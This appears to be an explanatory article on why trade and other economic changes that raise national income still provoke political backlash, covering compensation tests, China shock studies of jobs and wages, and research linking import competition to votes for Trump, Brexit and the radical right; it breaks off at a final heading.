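# Why aggregate gains from rapid change still provoke political backlash

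## How can a change enrich a country and still leave many people worse off?

An aggregate gain is a rise in a society's total income or welfare, regardless of how individual members fare. Cheaper imports, new machines and freer markets can all produce aggregate gains, but each has at some point provoked a political backlash, in which people use votes, protests or policy demands to try to stop or reverse the change or punish those responsible for it.

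Economic change has long provoked political backlash. The economist Dani Rodrik recounts in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization* (2017) that when world farm prices fell in the 1870s and 1880s, every European country except Britain raised its agricultural tariffs. American farmers of the same period built the first movement to call itself populist and opposed the gold standard, which they blamed for low crop prices and expensive credit. Researchers have since studied similar reactions to Chinese imports, automation and the sudden liberalization of post-communist economies, and they now ask the same questions about artificial intelligence.

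### Two meanings of "better off"

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any real policy qualifies, so in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

Suppose a tariff cut on furniture saves each of a million households $100 a year and costs each of 5,000 furniture workers $12,000 a year, net of what they save on furniture. The gains total $100 million a year and the losses $60 million, so the country is $40 million a year richer. An annual tax of $60 on each household would compensate the workers in full and still leave every household $40 ahead. If the government does this, the package is a Pareto improvement, because some people gain and nobody loses. If it doesn't, the tariff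 cut still passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners could compensate the losers, but each of the 5,000 workers is $12,000 a year poorer.

Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and hurt landowners. He wrote that whether the landowners should actually be compensated was "a political question", on which an economist as such could hardly give an opinion. Frieden (2019) points out in *The political economy of the globalization backlash* that winners do not like having their gains taxed away to pay losers, so compensation that is possible in theory often goes unpaid.

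The test also has a technical weakness. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and that reversing the change can then pass it as well. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that adding up everyone's gains and losses in dollars is safe, broadly, when relative prices stay the same or people's tastes are suitably alike. But trade works by changing relative prices. Economists still add up dollars because they have no better method, but a total such as "the country gained $40 million" counts a dollar saved by a rich household as equal to a dollar lost by a laid-off worker.

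In standard theory, trade leaves some people worse off. Suppose a country both makes and imports shirts, and imports push their price down by 10%. Under competition, the price of a shirt just covers what its makers pay for labour, land and capital. Those payments must therefore also fall by 10% on average, so at least one falls by 10% or more. People who live on that payment can buy no more shirts than before, and less of everything else. Rodrik's general proof requires only competition and a country that keeps producing some of the good it imports. The Stolper-Samuelson theorem of 1941 is a special case with two goods and two inputs. Neither result establishes whether the losers are a handful of landowners or half the workforce.

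### Why the losers make more noise

In the furniture example, the losers are outnumbered 200 to one but are more likely to turn up at a meeting. A worker facing a $12,000 loss has good reason to pay union dues, write to a legislator or change parties over it, while a household that saves $100 does not and may never notice the saving. The workers probably also share a factory, a town and a representative, which makes organising easier. Some of the winners don't lobby because they don't yet know they will gain, such as the people who will work for an export firm that opens in three years.

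This tendency has exceptions. In *The Rush to Free Trade in the Developing World*, Rodrik (1992) considers the removal of an import quota on steel. Domestic steelmakers lose, as do holders of import licences, who had been buying steel at the world price and selling it at the higher domestic price. Steel users gain slightly more than those two groups lose, but they include carmakers, who can hire lobbyists as easily as steelmakers can.

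The argument also explains lobbying better than elections, because five thousand workers cannot outvote a million households. Concentrated losses become a mass backlash only if many other people also oppose the change. Frieden suggests this can happen when a factory closes and local incomes and house prices fall, followed by tax revenue and then public services, so that people who never worked there lose as well. He calls the American evidence for this sequence suggestive. People who lose nothing may also join the backlash out of sympathy.

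### Redistribution per dollar of gain

Some changes redistribute a lot of income for a small net gain. In a 1992 paper, Rodrik proposed measuring this with the "political cost-benefit ratio", the number of dollars that pass from one group to another for every dollar the country gains overall. For tariffs, this ratio rises as the tariff gets lower.

In a hypothetical example, a country buys 100 million units a year of a good with a world price of $1, some imported and some made at home. Every one-cent fall in the domestic price raises imports by 500,000 units. The country then cuts its tariff on the good by one percentage point.

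Buyers save one cent on each of 100 million units, or $1 million in total. Almost all of that is a transfer from domestic producers and the treasury, and its size does not depend on the level of the tariff.

The net gain comes only from the extra imports. With a 40% tariff, the domestic price is $1.40. Each extra imported unit costs the country $1 and either goes to a buyer who values it at about $1.40 or replaces one that cost about $1.40 to make at home. The gain is 40 cents a unit, or $200,000 in all. With a 5% tariff, the gain is five cents a unit, or $25,000.

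So the ratio is 5 at a 40% tariff and 40 at a 5% tariff, eight times as high. In general, if *C* is the quantity bought, *s* the rise in imports per dollar of price reduction and *t* the tariff, a small cut *d* transfers *C* × *d* and yields a net gain of *t* × *s* × *d*. The ratio is *C* / (*s* × *t*). With *C* and *s* held constant it is inversely proportional to the tariff, and 40 divided by 5 is 8. (Counting only what the losers lose, which is the buyers' saving less the net gain, takes one off each ratio.)

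Rodrik's 2017 paper simulates removing the whole tariff in a model with low-skilled and high-skilled workers, where the industry that competes with imports relies mainly on low-skilled workers.

| Tariff removed | Change in low-skilled real wages | Rise in national income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −19.44% | 4.00% | 4.9 |
| 20% | −10.61% | 1.00% | 10.6 |
| 10% | −5.56% | 0.25% | 22.2 |
| 5% | −2.85% | 0.06% | 45.5 |

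These ratios divide one percentage by another, not dollars by dollars, but the pattern is the same. The ratio rises about ninefold from the top row to the bottom row. The increase is more than eightfold because the model's price change is not quite proportional to the tariff.

The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 seems to have redistributed a lot of income for little overall gain, since US tariffs on Mexican goods were already low. Rodrik cites one estimate that puts the US welfare gain at 0.08%, half of it a transfer from other countries through better import and export prices. Another study he cites found that wages of high-school dropouts in the most affected places grew 8 percentage points less over the 1990s than those of similar workers elsewhere. In *A Primer on Trade and Inequality* (2021), he guesses that by the late 1990s, if not earlier, rich countries had reached the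 point where freer trade brought much redistribution and little gain.

The result applies only to the removal of tariffs and similar barriers. If foreign producers become more efficient, the importing country saves money on every unit it already buys, and the gain need not be small relative to the transfer. This matters for the China shock, the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010, because US tariffs on Chinese goods did not change when China joined the World Trade Organization. The American losses from that surge may have been large, but Rodrik's ratio alone is not enough to establish that the gains were tiny.

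### What counts as a backlash

People who lose money because of a change do not necessarily act on it politically, and disliking a change is not in itself a backlash. People can worry about a change, or tell a pollster they dislike it, for decades without voting any differently.

*The Backlash Against Globalization* (Walter, 2021) defines the backlash as a significant fall in public, partisan or policy support for globalization, and examines each. Surveys from 15 countries in 1995, 2003 and 2013 show no large swing in public opinion. Respondents grew more doubtful about the benefits of free trade, but also less keen on limiting imports. Voting changed more. Across 37 mostly Western countries, the average vote share of radical-right parties rose from the 1990s to a record in the 2010s. These parties combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and hostility to established parties, and Walter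 argues that they gave existing sceptics something to vote for. On policy, she finds more of a slowdown than a reversal, although governments ended more investment treaties than they signed in 2017 and again in 2019.

Other scholars define backlash differently. *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?* (Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig, 2024) uses the term for a shift of voters and parties towards protection and isolation. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Alter and Zürn) is stricter, requiring a backlash to seek a return to an earlier social condition, pursue extraordinary goals with extraordinary tactics, and enter mainstream public debate. A campaign to tax a new machine might not meet that definition, since it doesn't seek to restore an earlier condition. But it would still be a policy demand aimed at punishing or slowing a change, and excluding such campaigns would omit much of what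 needs explaining.

Votes are an imperfect measure, because someone who votes for a radical-right party may care only about immigration or just want to annoy the government.

### Measuring a shock by comparing places

To find out whether an economic change caused job losses or affected how people voted, researchers compare places that stood to be affected more with places that stood to be affected less. They usually measure this exposure with a shift-share design, which combines national changes in each industry (the shifts) with that industry's share of local employment before the change (the shares).

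If imports from China rise by $10,000 per American worker in furniture and by $1,000 per worker in machinery, a town with 30% of its jobs in furniture and none in machinery has an exposure of $3,000 per worker (0.30 × $10,000). A town with 5% in furniture and 20% in machinery has an exposure of $700 per worker ($500 + $200). Researchers then test whether employment, or the vote, changed more in the first town. Studies of the United States typically compare 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work.

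A plain comparison could mislead, because furniture imports might jump as a result of American factories already failing for other reasons. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, whose 2013 study made the method famous, addressed this with an instrument, a variable that predicts exposure but should have no other connection to the outcome. They predicted each American zone's exposure from the growth of Chinese imports, industry by industry, in eight other high-income countries. An improvement in Chinese factories would raise Chinese furniture sales in those countries too, while a collapse limited to American furniture makers would not.

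*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) sets out the assumptions this approach requires. The growth of Chinese exports has to be as good as random across many industries, and in particular unrelated to other troubles in the places where those industries cluster. Towns need not have acquired their industries at random. A slump in demand common to all rich countries would still cause problems. Checks on the original data are fairly reassuring. The industries China moved into did not differ systematically from others beforehand in skills, wages or computer investment.

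The estimated job losses from Chinese competition do get smaller when researchers control for the manufacturing share in each period, especially for total employment. This control matters because only manufacturing faces that competition, so places with more manufacturing automatically score higher on exposure, and manufacturing was also shrinking for other reasons.

Political scientists have used the design less carefully, according to *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (Park 2026), an unfinished manuscript that Park's advisers posted after his death. Only about half of the articles since 2021 cite either of the accepted justifications for the method, and many of those do not test the one they cite. When Park re-ran a prominent study of Chinese imports and voting in Western Europe with what he considered the correct procedure, the result was no longer statistically significant. One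 problem with such studies is that places with similar industries tend to suffer the same unseen shocks, even when they are far apart, so treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

Even a flawless comparison between areas can't show a shock's national effect. Suppose a shock destroys 6% of jobs in exposed areas and 2% in sheltered ones. The comparison gives an effect of four percentage points. It gives the same result if exposed areas lose 1% of their jobs and sheltered ones gain 3%, but in that case the country may have gained jobs. Anything that affects every area equally, such as cheaper goods or a change in interest rates, cancels out of the comparison. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

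Estimating total US job losses from Chinese competition requires a model of how losses in one place affect demand in others, and the estimate depends heavily on the model. Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2021), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, found that even commuting zones that seemed sheltered suffered when they were near a hard-hit zone. They estimate total losses at roughly ten times the figure from an earlier model of the same shock.

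The same limit applies to votes. A shift-share study can show that more exposed places moved further towards a party than less exposed ones did. But if television coverage of closed factories in Ohio also moves voters in Arizona, the study won't measure that shared movement, because it cancels out of the comparison.

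## Who gained and who lost from the China shock?

In 1991, Chinese goods made up 0.7% of the manufactured goods Americans bought. The share was only 2.0% in 2000, the year before China joined the World Trade Organization, but it reached 7.9% in 2007 and then levelled off (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Places versus people*). Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) found that commuting zones more exposed to Chinese imports lost manufacturing jobs and did not gain enough other jobs to replace them. Researchers later found the same pattern in several other rich countries, with smaller losses in Germany.

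The best-known models of the whole economy show a small gain for the United States from the China shock. Evidence on prices suggests that these models may understate consumers' gains, and evidence on jobs suggests that they understate workers' losses.

### The national gain

*Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) models more than a thousand American labour markets, one for each industry in each state. It compares what happened after 2000 with a simulation in which Chinese productivity stayed the same. By this comparison, the China shock eliminated about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs, or 16% of those that disappeared between 2000 and 2007, but the country as a whole gained.

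In the 2018 version of their paper, Caliendo and colleagues estimate the gain at 0.2%, with individual labour markets ranging from a loss of about 0.8% to a gain of 1%. Cheap Chinese parts and materials helped construction and services expand, and some former manufacturing workers found jobs there. But changing industry or moving to another state is costly and slow, so the gains took time to arrive, and real wages in manufacturing fell in the meantime.

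These estimates are sensitive to how the model is built. *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics*, an earlier version from 2015, estimated a loss of about a million jobs, a short-run gain of 0.2% and a long-run gain of 6.7%.

### How the gain divides between places

*Slicing the Pie* (Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi, 2021) estimates a similar total gain, 0.22% of real income, using a model that makes it easier to see who loses and why. The model groups American workers by commuting zone and divides the economy into 13 manufacturing industries and one sector for everything else. It assumes that each worker is better at some kinds of work than others and takes the job that pays best.

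Suppose a worker can earn $50,000 a year in an American textile mill or $42,000 in a shop. Chinese textile makers then become more productive, which lowers pay in American mills. If pay falls by 10%, she stays at the mill and loses $5,000. If pay falls by 20%, the mill offers her only $40,000, so she moves to the shop and loses $8,000. A mill worker who could have earned $49,000 in the shop would have lost only $1,000.

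The parameter κ (kappa) measures how easily workers can switch in this way. When κ is very large, everyone is equally good at every job and nobody has to take a pay cut to move. As κ falls towards 1, its lowest possible value, switching gives workers less and less protection. For a zone *g*, the model gives:

new real income ÷ old real income = *A* × ∏ₛ (π̂ₛ)^(−βₛ/κ)

*A* is the gain from cheaper imports with American wages held fixed, and it is the same in every zone. In the second part, βₛ is the share of spending that goes to sector *s*, and π̂ₛ is the share of the zone's workers in that sector after the shock divided by the share before it. The symbol ∏ means the terms for all sectors are multiplied together.

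Suppose people spend 20% of their income on manufactures and 80% on everything else, and manufacturing shrinks from 40% of a zone's jobs to 36%. Then π̂ is 0.9 for manufacturing and 1.067 for everything else. With κ at 1.5, the second part of the formula is 0.9^(−0.133) × 1.067^(−0.533), or about 0.98. The zone loses 2%, before counting the shared gain *A*. With κ at 3, the same shift in jobs would mean a loss of only 1%, because a small pay cut is enough to make people move when switching is easy.

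If κ is 1.5, a zone with 10% of its jobs in manufacturing would gain about 1.2% from the same change in pay. It buys more manufactured goods than it makes, so it benefits when manufacturing wages fall.

Galle and colleagues estimated κ from how far average earnings fell in zones where Chinese imports pushed workers out of manufacturing. In one version, earnings fell by 0.64% for every 1% rise in the share of workers outside manufacturing. In their model, κ is 1 divided by 0.64, or 1.56. Other versions gave values from 1.42 to 2.79, and the researchers chose 1.5.

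| κ | National gain | Worst-hit zone | Zone that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 0.24% | −1.73% | +2.32% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | −1.42% | +1.64% |
| 3 | 0.20% | −0.90% | +0.97% |
| Infinite | 0.20% | +0.20% | +0.20% |

The national gain is nearly the same in every row, while the worst loss ranges from zero to 1.73%. You can therefore infer very little from a national gain of 0.2% about how badly anyone was hurt.

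With κ at 1.5, average real income falls in zones that hold 15.9% of the population. The worst loss, 1.42%, is about five times the average zone's gain of 0.27%. A household with an income of $60,000 would lose about $850 a year in the worst-hit zone and gain about $160 in the average one. Many of the zones that lost or gained little are in Southern Appalachia. When Galle and colleagues add trade in parts and materials to the model, the national gain rises to 0.37% and the worst loss shrinks to 1.07%.

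These figures are averages for places, so 15.9% is not the share of Americans who lost. A zone can gain on average while many of its factory workers take pay cuts.

### Cheaper goods

These models use trade flows to calculate the benefit to consumers. Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, instead used the detailed price records behind the US consumer price index. They compared product categories and found that prices fell by 1.91% for each percentage point of the American market that Chinese imports gained. This is about ten times the effect in standard trade models. An earlier draft of the paper, from 2018, put the fall at three percentage points.

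A large part of the decline in prices came from goods made in the United States. American producers probably accepted lower profit margins to compete. Jaravel and Sager found that wages and material costs had changed far too little to explain the decline. Prices also fell more in the categories that poorer households tend to buy.

By one estimate, consumers gained about $411,000 for every job that Chinese imports displaced, enough for them to compensate the worker for many years of lower earnings. The average household could buy about $1,500 more in 2007 than it could have without the growth in trade since 2000. If prices had fallen only as much as standard models predict, the gain would have been about $40,000 per displaced job, or roughly a year's pay.

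The larger figure probably overstates the country's gain. When an American company cuts its profit margin, its customers gain and its owners lose, so some of the $411,000 is a transfer between Americans. The estimate also comes from comparing product categories, and Jaravel and Sager acknowledge that it leaves out effects on the whole economy. For instance, if workers who lost factory jobs found others elsewhere, fewer jobs would be lost nationally and the gain per lost job would be larger.

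### How many jobs did the country lose?

Adão and colleagues estimate that the China shock eliminated between 3.4 and 4.8 million American jobs from 1990 to 2007, about half of them through effects that spread between commuting zones. Caliendo and colleagues estimate a loss of 550,000 jobs, counting only manufacturing and a shorter period, but those differences are not the main reason for the gap.

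In the model Adão and colleagues use, a zone that loses factories also becomes less productive, because businesses benefit from being near each other. People in the model are also quick to stop working when wages fall. Models that predict small job losses usually leave out the first effect and weaken the second. In those models, cheaper imports also do more to raise employment.

Economists can partly test these assumptions, because each model predicts how much worse exposed zones should do than sheltered ones. When Adão and colleagues used the assumptions of the low-loss models, the predicted differences were much smaller than the real ones. This is good evidence that 550,000 is too low, but weaker evidence for 3.4 million or more, because the missing intercept problem applies to this test too.

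Their results also cast some doubt on the national gain. Average real wages fall by 2 percentage points in the basic version of their model, and by 0.35 points in a version where cheap imports reduce businesses' costs.

### Places recovered, but many workers did not

In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues follow workers aged 18 to 64 in 43 states from 2000 to 2019, using payroll records that the US Census Bureau links to census and tax data. This lets them tell whether new jobs in a town went to laid-off workers or to people who moved in, which a study that compares snapshots of the town can't do.

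The table shows their estimates for a zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average, compared with an average zone. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

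Manufacturing jobs never came back, and by 2019 these zones had lost about one in seven of them. Other employers added few jobs in the first decade, but after 2010 they added more than enough to replace the lost ones. Even so, a smaller share of people had jobs, although by 2019 that difference was no longer statistically significant.

Employment can grow while the employment rate falls if the working-age population grows faster. A town with 1,000 working-age people and 700 jobs has an employment rate of 70%. If it gains 21 jobs and 50 working-age people, the rate falls to 68.7%. In the exposed zones, the working-age population grew by 3% to 5% relative to other zones, depending on how Autor and colleagues adjusted for earlier trends.

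The new jobs also paid less. More than 80% of the lost manufacturing jobs were in the middle or top third of the national earnings distribution, while 62% of the net growth in jobs was in the bottom third and only 6% in the top third. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in supermarkets and restaurants. Manufacturing had paid people without a college degree unusually well. In 2000, 40% of its workers without degrees were in the top third of earners, compared with 23% in other sectors.

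Most of the new jobs didn't go to former factory workers. Workers who moved from manufacturing into other local jobs accounted for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing jobs and 6% of the growth in other jobs. The new workers were mainly immigrants taking their first American job and people who had been under 18 in 2000, many of them US-born Hispanics. College graduates accounted for about nine-tenths of the net increase in employment, and women for about three-quarters.

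US-born white and Black workers without degrees bore almost all the net losses. Black workers held only 9% of manufacturing jobs in 2000, but Black workers without degrees had a net loss nearly as large as that of white workers without degrees.

Workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave places that lost their factories. They may have lacked the money to move or wanted to stay near family, and falling house prices may have made staying cheaper. Other places may also have been losing factories. Autor and colleagues don't settle on one explanation, but the finding counts against models that rely on people moving away, such as Caliendo and colleagues'. Galle and colleagues assume that nobody moves between zones, which is closer to what happened.

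Autor and colleagues raise the possibility, which they leave for future research to test, that the lack of movement also helps explain the new jobs. As former factory workers grow old in the same town, Social Security and Medicare bring in federal money, some of which pays for local health care. Younger workers may then arrive to provide that care, and their children would need schools.

More than half of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never entered the industry. Many jobs therefore disappeared without anyone being laid off. For example, a factory might not have replaced a worker who retired, and a school-leaver who would once have taken that job might have worked in a shop instead.

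Autor and colleagues also followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, the employment rate of those in exposed zones had fallen by almost one percentage point relative to similar workers elsewhere. The study's summary calls this loss permanent, but its estimates show that about two-thirds of the gap had closed by 2019.

The damage to their careers lasted longer. Workers who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners became less likely to reach the top third, and those in the middle became more likely to fall to the bottom. Some missed out on higher pay even though they never left manufacturing. Workers who had started in the top third did better, and by 2019 their employment rate had almost caught up.

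Local job figures can hide this kind of loss. Suppose a factory closes and 100 people lose jobs that paid $55,000. Sixty of them find work at $35,000 and the other 40 stop working. Ten years later, a new clinic and a supermarket hire 50 school-leavers and newcomers. The town now has 110 jobs in place of the original 100, but none of the former factory workers has recovered what they lost.

Even data on individual workers can understate some of the loss, because Autor and colleagues stop counting people when they turn 65. Anyone over 45 in 2000 was out of the data by 2019. A machinist who lost his job at 50 in 2003 and never worked again would lower the employment rate in 2010 but not in 2019.

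## Did import competition change how people voted?

Places that faced more competition from Chinese imports did vote differently afterwards. In most studies they moved to the right, usually by one or two percentage points compared with less exposed places. A shift of that size can decide a close election, but it accounts for only a small part of the support for Donald Trump, Brexit or the radical right.

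### American elections

NAFTA seems to have cost the Democrats votes in the places it hit hardest. In a 2024 study, Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko, Ebonya Washington and Gavin Wright looked at counties that in 1990 had many jobs in industries vulnerable to Mexican competition. These counties had historically voted Democratic, but they turned away from the party in the mid-1990s, after President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, pushed the agreement through Congress. By 2000, most of their votes in House elections went to Republicans.

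Chinese import competition at first helped the Democrats. Yi Che and co-authors found in a 2022 study that exposed counties moved towards the party in congressional elections during the 2000s. House Democrats were then more likely than Republicans to vote for limits on imports, so people hurt by trade had a reason to prefer them.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, followed elections up to 2016 and found that Republicans eventually gained. They measured exposure much as the job studies did, with the same kind of instrument. The table compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

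| Outcome | Effect of higher exposure (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Republican share of presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 | 0.0 to 1.9 |
| Republican share of presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| Republican share of House vote, 2002–2010 | −0.5 | −6.3 to 5.2 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat, 2002–2010 | +11.8 | 0.2 to 23.4 |
| Turnout of registered voters in House elections, 2002–2010 | +2.6 | 0.7 to 4.4 |

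The presidential results just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also conflict with an early draft by Che and co-authors, which found that exposure hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Autor and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different period and to a demanding statistical model, but don't resolve it.

Republicans won more House seats without winning more votes, which can happen if they gain votes in close districts and lose them in safe Republican ones. Suppose Republicans have 40%, 49% and 70% of the vote in three districts of equal size. If they then get 40%, 51% and 67%, their average share falls slightly, but they win two seats instead of one. Autor and colleagues found signs of this pattern in exposed districts, although none of the separate estimates is precise.

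Exposure to Chinese imports made no difference to Republicans' chances of winning House seats in 2004, 2006 or 2008. It began to help them in 2010, when the Tea Party, a movement of strongly conservative Republicans, brought many new members into Congress, and the effect lasted until at least 2016. Most of the growth in Chinese imports had happened by 2008, so the political response came late, and which party benefited seems to have depended on what each was offering at the time.

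The effect also depended on an area's racial makeup. Exposed counties with a non-Hispanic white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where non-Hispanic whites were a minority became 21.5 percentage points more likely to elect liberal Democrats between 2002 and 2016. Both groups of counties became less likely to elect moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data like this raises the risk of a chance finding. If the difference is real, lost income alone can't explain which way voters turn, and some researchers look to threatened social status instead.

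Autor and colleagues cite work by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that representatives of districts exposed to import competition became more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts and about twice as large in competitive ones. This may help explain how Republicans could gain from a trade shock even though their party had favoured free trade since the 1950s.

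### Brexit and the European radical right

In June 2016, 51.9% of voters in Britain's referendum chose to leave the European Union. Colantone and Stanig (2016), in *Global Competition and Brexit*, compared the results in 167 regions of Great Britain. They measured each region's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 in the industries where its people had worked in 1989. The Leave vote was about two percentage points higher where exposure was one standard deviation higher.

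They compared regions only with others in the same part of the country, so Scotland's distinctive politics, for example, can't explain the result. In Wales, their estimate implies that support for Leave should have been 4.5 points higher in the heavily exposed Gwent Valleys than in the lightly exposed area around Cardiff. The actual gap was 16 points, so even between areas with such different exposure, Chinese imports account for little more than a quarter of the difference.

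Many Leave voters gave immigration as a reason for their choice. Colantone and Stanig found that regions with more immigrants, or more recent arrivals, were no more likely to vote Leave, although the version of their study published in 2018 did find a link with immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU. They then used a survey of about 31,000 people from just before the referendum. Hostility to immigration predicted a Leave vote very well, and import exposure predicted almost nothing once they controlled for that hostility.

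Colantone and Stanig argue that imports influenced votes by changing attitudes toward immigration, because people in exposed regions were also more hostile to it. On this view, voters blamed immigrants for a decline that had other causes. The argument is plausible, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. People in old textile towns might have been warier of immigration before the Chinese imports arrived.

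The same researchers studied 76 parliamentary elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. For each election, they compared regions within the same country by how much Chinese imports had grown over the previous two years. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Stanig and Colantone (2018) report that more exposed regions moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties. In *Globalisation and economic nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig estimate that the radical-right vote share was 0.7 percentage points higher in a region at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. These parties won 5% of the vote on average, so the difference is about a seventh of their usual support.

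Exposed regions did not turn to left-wing parties that promised more redistribution. Colantone and colleagues point out that this is odd if voters mainly wanted a larger share of the gains from trade. The European estimates are also less certain than they appear, because the findings of a prominent study of Western Europe were no longer statistically significant in Park's reanalysis.

### Tipping an election and explaining a vote

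Suppose 100,000 people vote and candidate A beats candidate B by 51,000 to 49,000, but 2,000 of A's voters would have chosen B if the local factories had not closed. Without the closures, A would have lost by 49,000 to 51,000. Those 2,000 people, 2% of all voters, decided the election, but they were less than 4% of A's voters. The closures don't explain why the other 49,000 voted for A.

The political scientist Yotam Margalit drew this distinction in 2019, arguing that researchers were confusing whether economic insecurity can tip elections with how much of the support for populism it explains. Populism here means politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. A campaign manager cares most about the 2,000 votes, while someone asking why populist parties have become so large cares more about the 49,000.

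Import competition had a small but decisive effect on the 2016 presidential election. Trump won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan by less than one percentage point each. Autor and colleagues calculate that he would have lost all three states, and therefore the presidency, if the China shock had been half as large and everything else had stayed the same. They call this scenario restrictive because it counts only the shift in each area's presidential vote. It leaves out, for instance, any influence on the campaign from conservatives whom exposed districts had already elected to Congress.

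A rough calculation for Brexit gives a similar answer. The average British region had an exposure of 0.32 on Colantone and Stanig's scale, or about 2.3 standard deviations of 0.14 each. At two percentage points per standard deviation, removing the shock entirely would cut the Leave vote by about 4.6 points, from 51.9% to 47.3%, and Remain would win. But those 4.6 points are only about 9% of the Leave vote.

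This calculation uses differences between regions to estimate a national effect, so it misses any effect common to all regions (the missing intercept problem). The true effect could be larger or smaller.

### How much of populism does economics explain?

Trade is only one source of economic insecurity. A meta-analysis combines the results of 36 studies of how insecurity affects support for populism. The studies look at imports, automation, spending cuts, debt and several other causes of insecurity, and all use methods meant to separate cause from correlation. The blog post *Does economic hardship really explain populism?* discusses the results, including a rule of thumb that insecurity explains about a third of the recent surge in populism.

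A surge is only the increase in a party's support. If a party grows from 9% to 15% of the vote and insecurity explains a third of that growth, insecurity accounts for two of the six added points, or about 13% of the party's voters. The rule of thumb is therefore easier to reconcile with Margalit's argument than it first appears.

The evidence linking imports to populism is weaker than the evidence for insecurity in general. All 36 studies report a link between some kind of insecurity and populism, but most contain several estimates, and these vary. Of the 47 estimates for import exposure, 28 are positive and 19 show no effect or a negative one. The results for job insecurity are similar, with 24 of 42 estimates positive. The results for spending cuts and people's own sense of hardship are more consistent.

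That sense of hardship is difficult to interpret because people often misjudge the economy, and their judgement depends partly on which party they support and what they read. Someone may say that times are hard because they already dislike the government. A link between perceived hardship and populist voting may therefore partly reflect the political feeling it is supposed to explain.

Publication bias is another problem. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. If this happens often, small, imprecise studies will tend to report larger effects than big, precise ones, because the small ones get published only when their results are striking. The 36 studies show this pattern. Correcting for it cuts the average partial correlation between insecurity and populism, which measures how strongly the two go together after accounting for other factors, from 0.058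 to 0.016.

The corrected average is still statistically distinguishable from zero, so economic insecurity probably has some effect. But the correction reduces the average by more than 70%, so a third is probably too high for a typical case. The same reduction can't be applied directly to the one-third estimate, because the partial correlations in this meta-analysis mainly reflect how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not how many votes it moved.

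The blog post is also wrong to infer that if economics explains one third of the surge, other things must explain the remaining two thirds. When causes work together, their shares can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a voter switches to a radical-right party only because her town lost its factory and a politician then blamed immigrants. If either had not happened, she would not have switched, so each explains the whole of her switch.

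Colantone and colleagues think trade, automation, spending cuts, immigration and cultural worries commonly combine to produce a backlash. They call this "comorbidity", the medical term for having several illnesses at once. If they are right, there may be no single correct answer to how much of populism is economic.

### Exposed places and the people who lost jobs

There is surprisingly weak evidence that the extra votes for Brexit or the radical right came from people who had lost factory jobs. In her 2021 review, Walter called the evidence that people directly hurt by globalization vote against it "mixed". Hays, Lim and Spoon go further, saying that people harmed by globalization are no more likely than others to support right-wing populism, although regions exposed to trade are more likely to.

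Import competition can change how a town votes even if laid-off workers react no differently from their neighbours. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, of whom 500 lost their jobs to imports, and the shock raises the Leave vote by two points, or 200 votes. If only the 500 reacted, 40% of them must have changed sides, but if everyone reacted equally, just 2% of each group did. A survey comparing laid-off workers with their neighbours would then find no difference between them, which might be misread as evidence that imports had no effect. The effect would appear only in a comparison with other towns.

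Colantone and Stanig's results look more like the second case. In Britain, exposure to Chinese imports had about the same effect on people in service jobs as on everyone else, except retired people, who did not seem to react. In the rest of Western Europe, public-sector workers, whose jobs faced little threat from Chinese factories, responded much like other people in their region. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting, or voting based on how one's community or country is doing rather than on one's own finances.

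The surveys classify people by their current situation, so a former textile worker who now works in a supermarket counts as a service worker, even if he lost his old job because of imports. Some of the apparent sympathy of unaffected people may therefore come from people who were affected years ago. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because in the American records few former manufacturing workers moved into other local jobs.

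Service workers can also lose money when a nearby factory closes, so their votes might reflect concern for their own finances rather than for their neighbours. Studies of voting can't easily separate the two motives.

A place's vote can also change without anyone changing their mind. In the United States, exposure to import competition raised turnout, so some of the Republican gains may have come from people who had previously stayed home. The population of exposed areas also changed, so a county's voters in 2016 were a somewhat different group than in 2000. Election returns alone can't show whose votes caused the shift.

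### Votes moved more than opinions

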